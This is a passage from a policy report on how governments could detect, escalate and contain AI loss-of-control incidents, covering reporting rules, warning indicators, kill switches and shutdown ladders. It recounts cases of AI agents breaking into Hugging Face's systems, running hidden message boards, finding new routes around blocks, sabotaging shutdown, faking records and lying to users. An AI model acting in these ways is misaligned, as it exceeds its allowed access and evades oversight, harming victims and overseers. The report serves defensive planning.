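The thresholds are a bigger problem than the deadlines. No breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, according to Fischer and Presta. That definition mostly requires actual harm, so a company that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would probably not have to report it under these laws unless someone's life was already in danger.

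European law is written more broadly, but its scope is unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Hugging Face breach arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office anyway, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

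The broadest American definition of a reportable incident comes from federal guidance issued in October 2026, which is voluntary. It includes control incidents that affect nobody outside the company, and the guidance also provides channels for reporting near-misses. Officials have most to learn from near-misses, which can show that a safeguard is failing before anyone gets hurt, but no American law requires anyone to report them.

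### Should companies that report get legal protection?

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that in October the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At a meeting on 12 November, the task force tried an incentive instead. It advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website. The limit would apply for 12 months and might be extended.

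Constantin's account, which relies on Reuters, differs on who would be protected. It describes protection for banks, energy firms and emergency services that report attacks and weaknesses, but for AI developers it mentions only progress on reporting standards. The difference matters because protecting developers is contested, and protecting the company whose model carried out an attack is much harder to justify than protecting the victim.

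Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may show exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need those details to prevent a repeat, but a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff also needs them to prove fault. A company's lawyers will therefore want to say as little as possible for as long as possible. If legal protection persuades them to report on the first day, the government gains time it cannot get any other way.

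The case against forgiving companies for incidents they report is that liability gives them a reason to prevent incidents. Some people want more liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, discusses making developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if nobody can prove that they were careless, but he warns that this might not work and could hold back open-source AI. A company that expects forgiveness may spend less on safeguards, and it could use a report to protect itself from the consequences of an incident it had known about for weeks.

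It is also unclear how much of the silence comes from fear of regulators. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker intended to gain unauthorised access. If they are right, the offer removes a fairly small threat. A federal agency's promise would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a group of state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach. Companies would also still risk embarrassment and losing customers.

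A narrower offer would be more convincing. The government could promise not to use the contents of a company's report as evidence against it, provided the company reported the incident within, say, 24 hours of discovering it. The government could still penalise the underlying conduct if it could prove it in other ways, and a company that hid an incident would lose the protection. This would reward speed, which the November proposal, as described, does not. It is unknown whether this would change what companies do, but a 12-month trial could help answer that question if the government recorded how long each report took to arrive.

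### No agreed threshold for an emergency

Even with faster reports, officials still have to decide what to do with them. RAND's main study of this problem is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Somani and colleagues consider such cases increasingly plausible because researchers have seen advanced models deceive people, try to preserve themselves and show some ability to copy themselves.

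They found weaknesses at every stage. Governments and companies do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would affect those capabilities, or which warning signs are best. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Open-source models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them unobserved. Ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls are essential for containment but may not be enough, particularly if a system already controls significant resources.

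For a preparedness plan, their most important finding is that companies' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalating risks, and that "there are no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Two companies could therefore respond differently to the same behaviour, and an official who heard from both would have no standard for deciding which was right.

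Somani and colleagues make recommendations for all three stages:

- For detection, they want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for spotting it, improve the tests, share more information and keep track of computing resources.
- For escalation, they want developers to write clear protocols and practise them. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, set up disclosure channels, protect whistleblowers and coordinate across borders.
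- For containment, they call for fast and flexible measures, more research on containment and alignment, better protection of model weights, and stronger safety cultures.

By the end of 2026, governments had made some progress on this list. The October guidance gives American officials a definition of a control incident, and some reporting is now compulsory. A threshold for declaring an emergency is harder to agree on than a definition, because it commits people to act. Stix and colleagues draw the line between a minor deviation and real loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. That is precise, but a trigger based on damage comes too late.

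### Could seven warning signs serve as triggers?

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose watching for behaviour instead of damage. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrow their method from the intelligence analysts who watched for missile launches and troop movements during the Cold War. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to look for. An indication is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators:

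- Scheming: secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs, either by lying or by leaving out important facts.
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed.
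- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to produce good results in training.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safety properties over time in use.

These are useful instructions for people monitoring a model, but none works as an emergency trigger by itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven warning signs had already appeared by February 2026 in experiments, research or real use. In one set of experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Under a plan that required an emergency declaration at the first sign of self-preserving behaviour, officials would already have declared one.

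The indicators also differ in how easy they are to observe. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions, that a monitoring tool can pick up within minutes. Scheming is harder to establish because investigators have to work out what a model was trying to do, and they may still disagree months later. Wherever possible, a trigger should use evidence that monitoring tools can detect quickly.

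Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to solve the threshold problem with warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several incidents. Level 4 means widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, the control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and there is large-scale harm.

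The incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test of this scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute cases at Level 2, on the grounds that the behaviour had reached real systems and all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But it also found two indicators in the Hugging Face breach, and the February scale lists two indicators in the same system under Level 3. It found three in the British case, where an agent invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, and the scale lists three under Level 4.

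The scale does not make clear whether events must meet one of a level's conditions or several. Level 2 seems a sensible judgement of how serious the summer was, but an official following the written criteria could have defended 2, 3 or 4. To work as a trigger, the scale has to lead different officials to the same level when they assess the same events.

Counting indicators can also exaggerate small events. The coding assistant that wiped a company's database in 2025 created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and falsely told its user that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the case with deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, but call it isolated and quickly contained. If three indicators were enough for Level 4, which they label "severe", the incident would qualify.

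They also acknowledge that the systems may already be in use on a large scale by Level 4, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time to respond after detection. The indicators are therefore best suited to the early stages of a plan, where they can prompt a closer look. They cover only loss of control, so theft and AI-assisted attacks need separate triggers.

### Why most alarms would be false

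Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government office receives 1,000 reports a year, two of which describe a real emergency that is developing. An initial screen catches 90% of the real reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Genuine | Not genuine | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
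| Reports received | 2 | 998 | |
| Flagged by the first screen | 1.8 | 49.9 | About 3.5% |
| Flagged again by a second check | 1.62 | 2.5 | About 39% |

The first screen produces about 52 alarms a year, or one a week, and about 50 of them are false. Most are false even though the screen is quite accurate, because 5% of 998 is much more than 90% of two. If the office sends these alarms to a second, independent and equally accurate check, only about four a year remain, and about 39% of those are real.

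The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same company's logs, a misleading entry could make both wrong, and the share of alarms that are real might stay close to 3.5%. Officials would do better to check an alarm from a company's monitoring tool against an embedded assessor's view, the victim's records or intelligence reports.

The second check adds certainty, but it takes time and causes officials to miss more genuine cases. The first screen alone misses an average of one genuine case every five years, while the two together miss nearly two in the same period. When a report fails the second check, an office should therefore keep watching it for a while instead of closing it.

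These numbers may also explain some behaviour that looks careless in hindsight, because people who have seen dozens of false alarms learn to expect another. That may or may not have happened at OpenAI on 27 June, but a plan that relies on tired staff treating every alarm as real will eventually fail.

### Cheap steps first

A plan can deal with this by requiring different levels of confidence for different steps. After the first screen, there are about 28 false alarms for every genuine one, so a step is worth taking at that point only if delaying it in a genuine case would do more than 28 times as much harm as taking it needlessly. After the second check, there are about 1.5 false alarms for every genuine one, so the harm from delay only has to be more than about 1.5 times as great.

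A telephone call, a request to preserve the logs and a few hours of a specialist's time might cost $10,000. Doing this for all 50 false alarms would cost about $500,000 a year, which is very little for a government. Stopping a company's work for a day might cost $20 million. If officials did that after every first alarm, the false alarms would cost about $1 billion a year, and companies would soon stop reporting anything they could avoid reporting. If officials waited for the second check, the false alarms would cost about $50 million a year.

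A staged plan based on these figures might look like this:

1. When the first screen flags a report, a duty officer calls the company, asks it to preserve evidence and starts the second check. This happens about once a week.
2. When the second check agrees, senior officials hear about it the same day, and the government asks for steps that are easy to undo, such as cutting a system's network access or pausing it. This happens about four times a year.
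3. The head of government declares an emergency when there is good evidence of a serious threat and the companies involved cannot stop it by themselves.

The third trigger follows from the fact that an emergency needs government action. Officials can ask a company directly whether it can still switch the system off, whether it knows where every copy is, and whether anybody outside the company has to act. The answers may be wrong, but they are easier to check than a claim about whether a model is scheming. Under this test, the Hugging Face breach would probably have reached the second stage and stopped there.

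The stages should not always run in order. If somebody may be copying a model's weights, a second check that takes two days could end long after the copying is done. Disconnecting the servers in the meantime would be expensive if the alarm turned out to be false, but the company could reconnect them, whereas nobody could recall a stolen copy. The plan should therefore let officials ask for a reversible step like this on the first alarm when waiting would make the loss permanent. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as publicly accusing a foreign government, should wait for stronger evidence even when time is short.

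## What could a government do in the first hours, days and weeks?

Once a warning has passed a first check, officials have to choose a response, and private companies control most of the early options. A developer can pause its own model within minutes, but a government has to find the right company, persuade or order it to act, and then check that it did. The table, whose entries are judgements, lists the main steps in the order a plan would usually take them, although several can run at once.

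| When | Step | Who must cooperate | Cost | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Confirm the facts and preserve evidence | The developer, the victim and any cloud provider | Low | Yes |
| First hours | Stop a training run or service | The developer, or whoever is running the model | High for the developer, and for customers if a service stops | Yes, apart from the lost time |
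| First hours | Secure the weights | The developer and its data centres | Slower research | Yes |
| First two days | Cut off network access or computing power | Data centres, network companies, perhaps electricity utilities | Small for one server, enormous for a region | Usually, but not the harm it causes meanwhile |
| First two days | Warn infrastructure operators and allies | The people who receive the warning | Low, unless it is wrong or leaks | No |
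| First days | Inform the public | The companies involved | Alarm, and lost trust if the statement is wrong | No, they can only correct it |
| Days to weeks | Remove the cause | The developer, the victims and outside investigators | High, because some systems need rebuilding | Only in part |
| Weeks to months | Restore services | Everyone who shut something down | The risk that the trouble starts again | Yes, if the restrictions can return quickly |

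### Preserving the evidence

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is an unusually detailed public example of a developer stopping a model that had got out of hand. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account. According to OpenAI's technical report, this is how the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

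A government can speed this up by putting investigators in touch with each other. Doing so takes very few resources and matters most when the developer and the victim are in different countries or do not trust each other.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm, because cleaning a computer often destroys the record of what happened on it. Earlier in July, OpenAI staff copied the storage of an internal server that the company's agents had taken over, then rebuilt the server. The rebuild wiped the improvised message board the agents had been using to pass notes. A plan should likewise have responders copy a computer's storage before cleaning it.

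### Stopping the model and securing its weights

OpenAI was still shutting down versions of a model ten days after a security tool raised the alarm on 19 July. Responders soon began stopping the tests involved. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version, which had been getting little traffic.

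A company with full control of its own servers needed ten days to find the last running version. When a developer first says that everything is off, officials should treat that as provisional and ask again.

Stopping a training run is expensive, but the developer can mostly reverse it by resuming from a saved version of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its newest models, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

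McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that shutting down a service customers rely on could disrupt daily operations around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it. Before asking for a shutdown, officials should find out who uses the model. If a hospital depends on it, giving an hour's notice may prevent more harm than the delay would cause, though not if the model is attacking other hospitals.

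For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most alarms are false, so this will cause many needless pauses, but a short pause in a research environment does little harm. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

An automatic switch works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were missed in all ten runs, and only eight were caught in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they are a good reason to keep people who can stop a system by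 hand.

A pause does not protect the weights, so the developer must also secure them. OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps slow researchers down, but the developer can restore their access later.

### Cutting off the network or the power

If the developer cannot or will not act, somebody else has to cut the system off. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the options as a ladder and explain why each rung may fail:

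1. The developer, or the business using the system, monitors it. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and cancels its credentials. This fails if it has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on other people's computers.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building. The operator may refuse, be unreachable or have lost control of its own systems.
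5. Network companies disconnect the building. They have to block every path, and one missed path is a problem.
6. The electricity utility or grid operator cuts the power. This fails if backup power keeps the computers running, or if the system can use computers abroad.

Colgan and colleagues call the last rung, cutting the power, "at best a weak backstop". They conclude that American officials could not lawfully do it fast enough. In two recent events, data centres also carried on with on-site power after losing their grid connection.

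Cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on computers that officials can identify. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent is falsifying its logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent and can't shut it down.

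The example depends on the agent staying in one place. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more places to look, and they are smaller.

Governments might one day be able to cut off an AI's computing power without finding the building that houses it. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from an American think tank for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Countries with access to AI chips would have to agree to put this mechanism into all the most advanced ones, so a plan for 2027 can't rely on it.

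### Warning operators, allies and the public

A government can issue a warning quickly and easily, but it can't take it back. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over its internal server, and the next day it told the maker of the server's software about the flaw they had used. A government warning to power companies or banks should be just as specific, naming the flaw to fix or the activity to look for. An attacker may also learn from the warning what the defenders know, so the government should send it first to those who can act on it.

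Governments need to tell their allies about the crisis early because the allies may have to act too. If an AI system is running on servers in several countries, no single government can reach all of them without getting the other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. A foreign minister is more likely to agree to shut down a local data centre if they already know about the crisis when the request arrives.

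OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after connecting its models to the breach. That was quick, but people soon wanted more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement. That is reasonable for a full investigation, but other companies needed to know much sooner whether they were at risk. A government should therefore use its first statement to tell people what to do, what is still unknown and when to expect the next update.

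### Matching the response to the incident

The steps so far do not specify how far officials should go in responding. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers one of the few frameworks for deciding that. The framework covers only catastrophic loss of control and does not explain how to detect or verify it.

A response plan can help only if regaining control is possible, even if extremely costly. Where it would be impossible, governments have to act beforehand. They would identify what prevents recovery and change it, so that the same event would be extremely costly but recoverable. For example, they could make sure that people can always shut down large power stations by hand, whatever happens to the software.

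Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to people's countermeasures. Accidental loss of control comes from how systems are connected. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene, even if none of them is trying to escape. A society might also depend on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it.

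Accidental cases call for automatic circuit-breakers, installed in advance. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall very fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave their safe limits. A circuit-breaker disconnects systems from each other, gives people time to investigate, and is easy to reset. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

Adversarial cases call for deliberate escalation instead. Officials authorise each step, higher authorities approve the harsher ones, and every step stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an opponent.

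Three classes measure how severe an incident is, according to the measures it justifies:

| Class | What it justifies | Deliberate escalation, for adversarial cases | Circuit-breakers, for accidental cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, limits on what agents can do without a person |
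| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The Hugging Face breach was at most Class 0. The paper, which appeared before the breach, gives a similar Class 0 example: an agent in a data centre attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws, its operators end the run, and later tests take place somewhere more secure. The gap between Class 0 and the next class is large. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies or cooperating agents, so closing two or three data centres would rarely be enough.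 Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

The distinction between accidental and adversarial cases is useful in theory but hard to apply in the first few hours. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape from human control for its own sake. Yet they found new routes after staff had closed the old ones, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher admits that the paper does not explain how to tell the two apart. Until officials know which kind they face, they could treat any system that gets around a countermeasure as adversarial.

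The framework's rule for moving up a class also needs work. It suggests that a harsher class is justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a region's networks would do $10 billion of damage. One AI system has caused $12 billion of damage but is now inactive, while another has caused $1 billion and will probably cause $50 billion more. The rule justifies a shutdown in the first case, where it would achieve little, but not in the second, where it could prevent most of the harm. Officials should instead compare the damage a measure would do with the damage it would still prevent.

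Most of the framework is speculative above Class 0, because no incident has ever reached Class 1. Nobody has agreed on a number that should trip a circuit-breaker for AI, as a fall in prices does on an exchange. Gruetzemacher lists circuit-breakers for Class 2 in the table but writes in the text that they are mostly unsuitable there, because a false alarm would be so destructive. The text is right, because false alarms would be common. Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI system from trying to take over, which assumes, so far without evidence, that the system would weigh its chances cautiously.

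### Removing the threat before lifting the restrictions

Containment stops an AI system from operating freely but may leave it intact. The system could then do harm again once officials restore the networks and computers it was using. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containment and the return to normal. In an accidental case, this may only require switching off whatever allowed the AI agents to coordinate. But an adversarial system might have hidden copies of itself that start up again once the restrictions ease.

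The hidden copies are hypothetical, but the general problem has already occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI took its compromised server offline, and over two days it cancelled credentials and blocked the known routes to the internet. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a new route and rebuilt their message board, and by 11 July they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had blocked the earlier routes but was still running the model that had learned to look for them. On 19 July, agents from a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

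OpenAI restarted work in stages later in the summer, with small training runs and tests before large ones. Gruetzemacher recommends something similar, a "safe mode" in which systems run with limited functions until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

The rule is easy to follow when containment does little harm, as when a company keeps one model switched off for months. But no government could leave a country without electricity for weeks while experts try to prove that no copy of an AI system has survived, and the damage would grow every day. Officials might swap one restriction for another, for example by restoring the power but keeping the networks disconnected. Hospitals and water pumps could then run again while a distributed system stayed cut off. Replacing the affected computers would be the most certain solution, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for this short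 of an almost existential disaster.

### Three last resorts against an AI spread around the world

The most extreme case is an AI system that has spread across the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to such a system. Vermeer chose them because they might work globally and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

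The first is to use other AI against the rogue system. Two kinds of program have been suggested, though neither exists. One, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread through computers and use up the resources that the rogue system needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. The hunter could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But tight human control might constrain the hunter too much for it to win, and if it were given enough freedom to win, it might escape control too.

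The second is to shut down the internet, by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting the main physical junctions. This would be hard because the internet has no central switch, its many alternative routes help it survive failures, and much of the equipment is abroad. A capable AI system might find rarely used ways to communicate, while payments, emergency services and industrial controls would suffer at once. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

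The last option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, but the power grid could be badly damaged, so the attack might hurt people more than the AI system. Other nuclear states might also retaliate, because the explosions would look exactly like a first strike.

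Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable or effective. He finds AI countermeasures the most promising of them, but highly speculative. He also concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient. He considers preventing such a crisis the top priority.

Vermeer calls the paper preliminary, and it leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever officials can identify the target. The result is therefore no reason to give up on containment in general, but it does mean that a plan has to work before the system spreads. Gruetzemacher agrees with much of this, but he reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

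### When the weights are already out

Stolen or openly published weights are the hardest case because several of these steps fail. Switching off the developer's copy doesn't affect other copies, and securing the weights is pointless once they are published. Officials can cut off computing power only where they can find the computers, and a thief will presumably keep them in a country that won't help. Wasil and colleagues therefore want strong protection in place before a developer builds a sufficiently capable model.

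The remaining options are mostly defensive. Officials can warn likely targets and ask cloud providers to look for customers running the model, though this would miss copies running in private data centres. The developer can help because it knows the model's strengths and weaknesses, and it could let defenders use its own copy to find software flaws before an attacker does. If the model was stolen, negotiating with the thief may also help, because the thief might not want the weights to spread further either.

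This case may become more common. OpenAI expects that many models outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. Stopping one developer would then do little to reduce the danger.

### Prevention or resilience?

If governments cannot respond reliably to an AI system that has spread widely, and cannot recall the copies, it seems the money should go to prevention. Vermeer argues that if such a crisis has no effective solution, it is imperative never to face one. Prevention means protecting model weights, testing models before release, researching how to control them and, for some people, slowing development. The argument is strongest for the theft or publication of weights, where a day's delay can make a response impossible.

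One reply is that prevention will sometimes fail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because a small failure in one part affects others before anybody understands it. Companies are now putting fast and unpredictable AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to be a normal part of life. A country that copes well with them could be better off than one that developed the technology first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of progress.

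Perrow's theory makes frequent accidents plausible, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is inevitable. It supports adding resilience to prevention more than replacing prevention with resilience.

Resilience consists largely of ordinary precautions, such as keeping backups out of an intruder's reach. A water company whose staff can work the pumps by hand can disconnect its computer network and still supply water, and stocks of food and medicine give a country time when deliveries stop. Installing software fixes soon after they appear closes flaws before attackers use them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained further access through a flaw that was already public. Installing a fix sooner might have stopped that step, though not the earlier ones that used unknown flaws.

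These precautions work whether the cause is a rogue agent, a criminal or a storm. They also make drastic measures easier to choose. As Gruetzemacher points out, a minister who knows that hospitals can manage for three days without the internet is more likely to disconnect it in time.

Resilience is a much less convincing defence against the worst cases. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, argues that if society could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, even openly published AI would no longer threaten human survival. That is true, but it is very doubtful that society could do this, and spare generators and food stocks would not make it possible.

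An example with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a prevention programme and a resilience programme cost the same. Prevention halves the chance of both AI threats. Resilience cuts the damage from an ordinary disaster or a grid attack by 20%, but from a catastrophe by only 5%.

| | AI-run attack on the grid | Storm or ordinary cyberattack | Catastrophic loss of control |
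|---|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 2% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 trillion |
| Average yearly saving from prevention | $50 million | None | $2.5 billion |
| Average yearly saving from resilience | $20 million | $150 million | $250 million |

Resilience saves more than three times as much as prevention if the last column is left out, but prevention saves about six times as much as resilience if it is included. The two programmes save the same amount when the yearly chance of catastrophe is about one in 19,000. Backups and generators are therefore the better use of money for someone who considers runaway AI a fantasy, while prevention is the higher priority for someone who thinks it has even a one in 1,000 chance each year. The figures also depend on a prevention programme halving the risk, which nobody has shown it would do.

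## Which plans and legal powers exist now?

An emergency response needs a plan that assigns the work, and it needs legal powers in case someone refuses to cooperate. None of the governments compared here has published a complete plan for an AI emergency. They have mostly extended older arrangements for cyberattacks, disasters and product safety, which cover parts of the problem.

### American plans for cyber incidents

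The nearest thing to an American plan for AI emergencies is the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which divides the federal response to a major cyber incident into three jobs. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, pursues the attacker. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victim protect its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. CISA published a draft update in December 2024.

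This division would work reasonably well for an AI-run attack on a power company, because the victim needs much the same help whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because somebody had to help OpenAI find and shut down every running version of its models, and none of the three jobs clearly includes that. The plan also starts with an incident on somebody's network, so it offers little help when AI research is slipping out of control inside a laboratory.

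In January 2025 CISA added an AI playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and what CISA will do with it. CISA tested a draft with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook is useful for spreading a warning, but it deals mainly with attacks on AI systems and gives nobody the power to issue orders.

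Six months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for AI to become part of "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Progress has been slow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical guidelines, held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed two basic tasks as future work: updating the general guidelines for cyber incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users of AI are each responsible for.

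CISA has also given its staff new guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). This should help a duty officer decide what to escalate to senior officials, whether or not AI is involved.

### Ten practices for developers

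The government's most specific advice on uncontrolled agents is for the companies that build them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

1. Prepare: build technical controls (practice 1) and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (practice 2).
2. Detect: watch for unexpected activity (practice 3), and check and protect the monitors that do the watching (practice 4).
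3. Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence (practice 5), and limit and shut down the unwanted activity (practice 6).
4. Recover: verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents (practice 7).
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10).

The agencies wrote these mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They want developers to consult all ten throughout an incident, so the order does not show when to use each one.

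Several of the preparations address problems that occurred at OpenAI. Developers should confine communication between agents to the intended channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had built their own message board. Where possible, developers should discard computing infrastructure after one use, which might have removed the material that later agents used to regain access. Agents' necessary network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, preferably to listed destinations only. Developers should look especially hard for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies also want security designed on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, an assumption that the summer's events support.

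Other preparations are organisational. A developer should write a policy that links defined scenarios to intended responses, enforce it automatically, and build a quick way to block or end an agent's activity. It should also run drills, work with independent auditors, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Practice 7 addresses OpenAI's mistake in July of restarting its tests too soon.

The agencies tell developers to score the severity of incidents but leave further work on the scores for later. Until they finish it, two developers may still rate the same event differently, a problem RAND complained about in 2025.

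The definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If criminals hide commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies count the agent's action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. In the first hour, nobody may know whether an agent is acting without instructions or has been hijacked, so a company that sends the two cases to different teams could waste time deciding which team should respond. The definition is usefully broad in another respect, because it includes unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery, even when these are not cyber incidents.

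The practices also do not replace a government plan. Under Practice 9, a developer should notify the government, but the document does not cover what officials do next.

### Who would be in charge in Washington?

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in a social media post on 4 October 2026, has the best claim to lead. Five days earlier, the White House had unveiled an executive order and an accord with the industry under which AI companies would in effect police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

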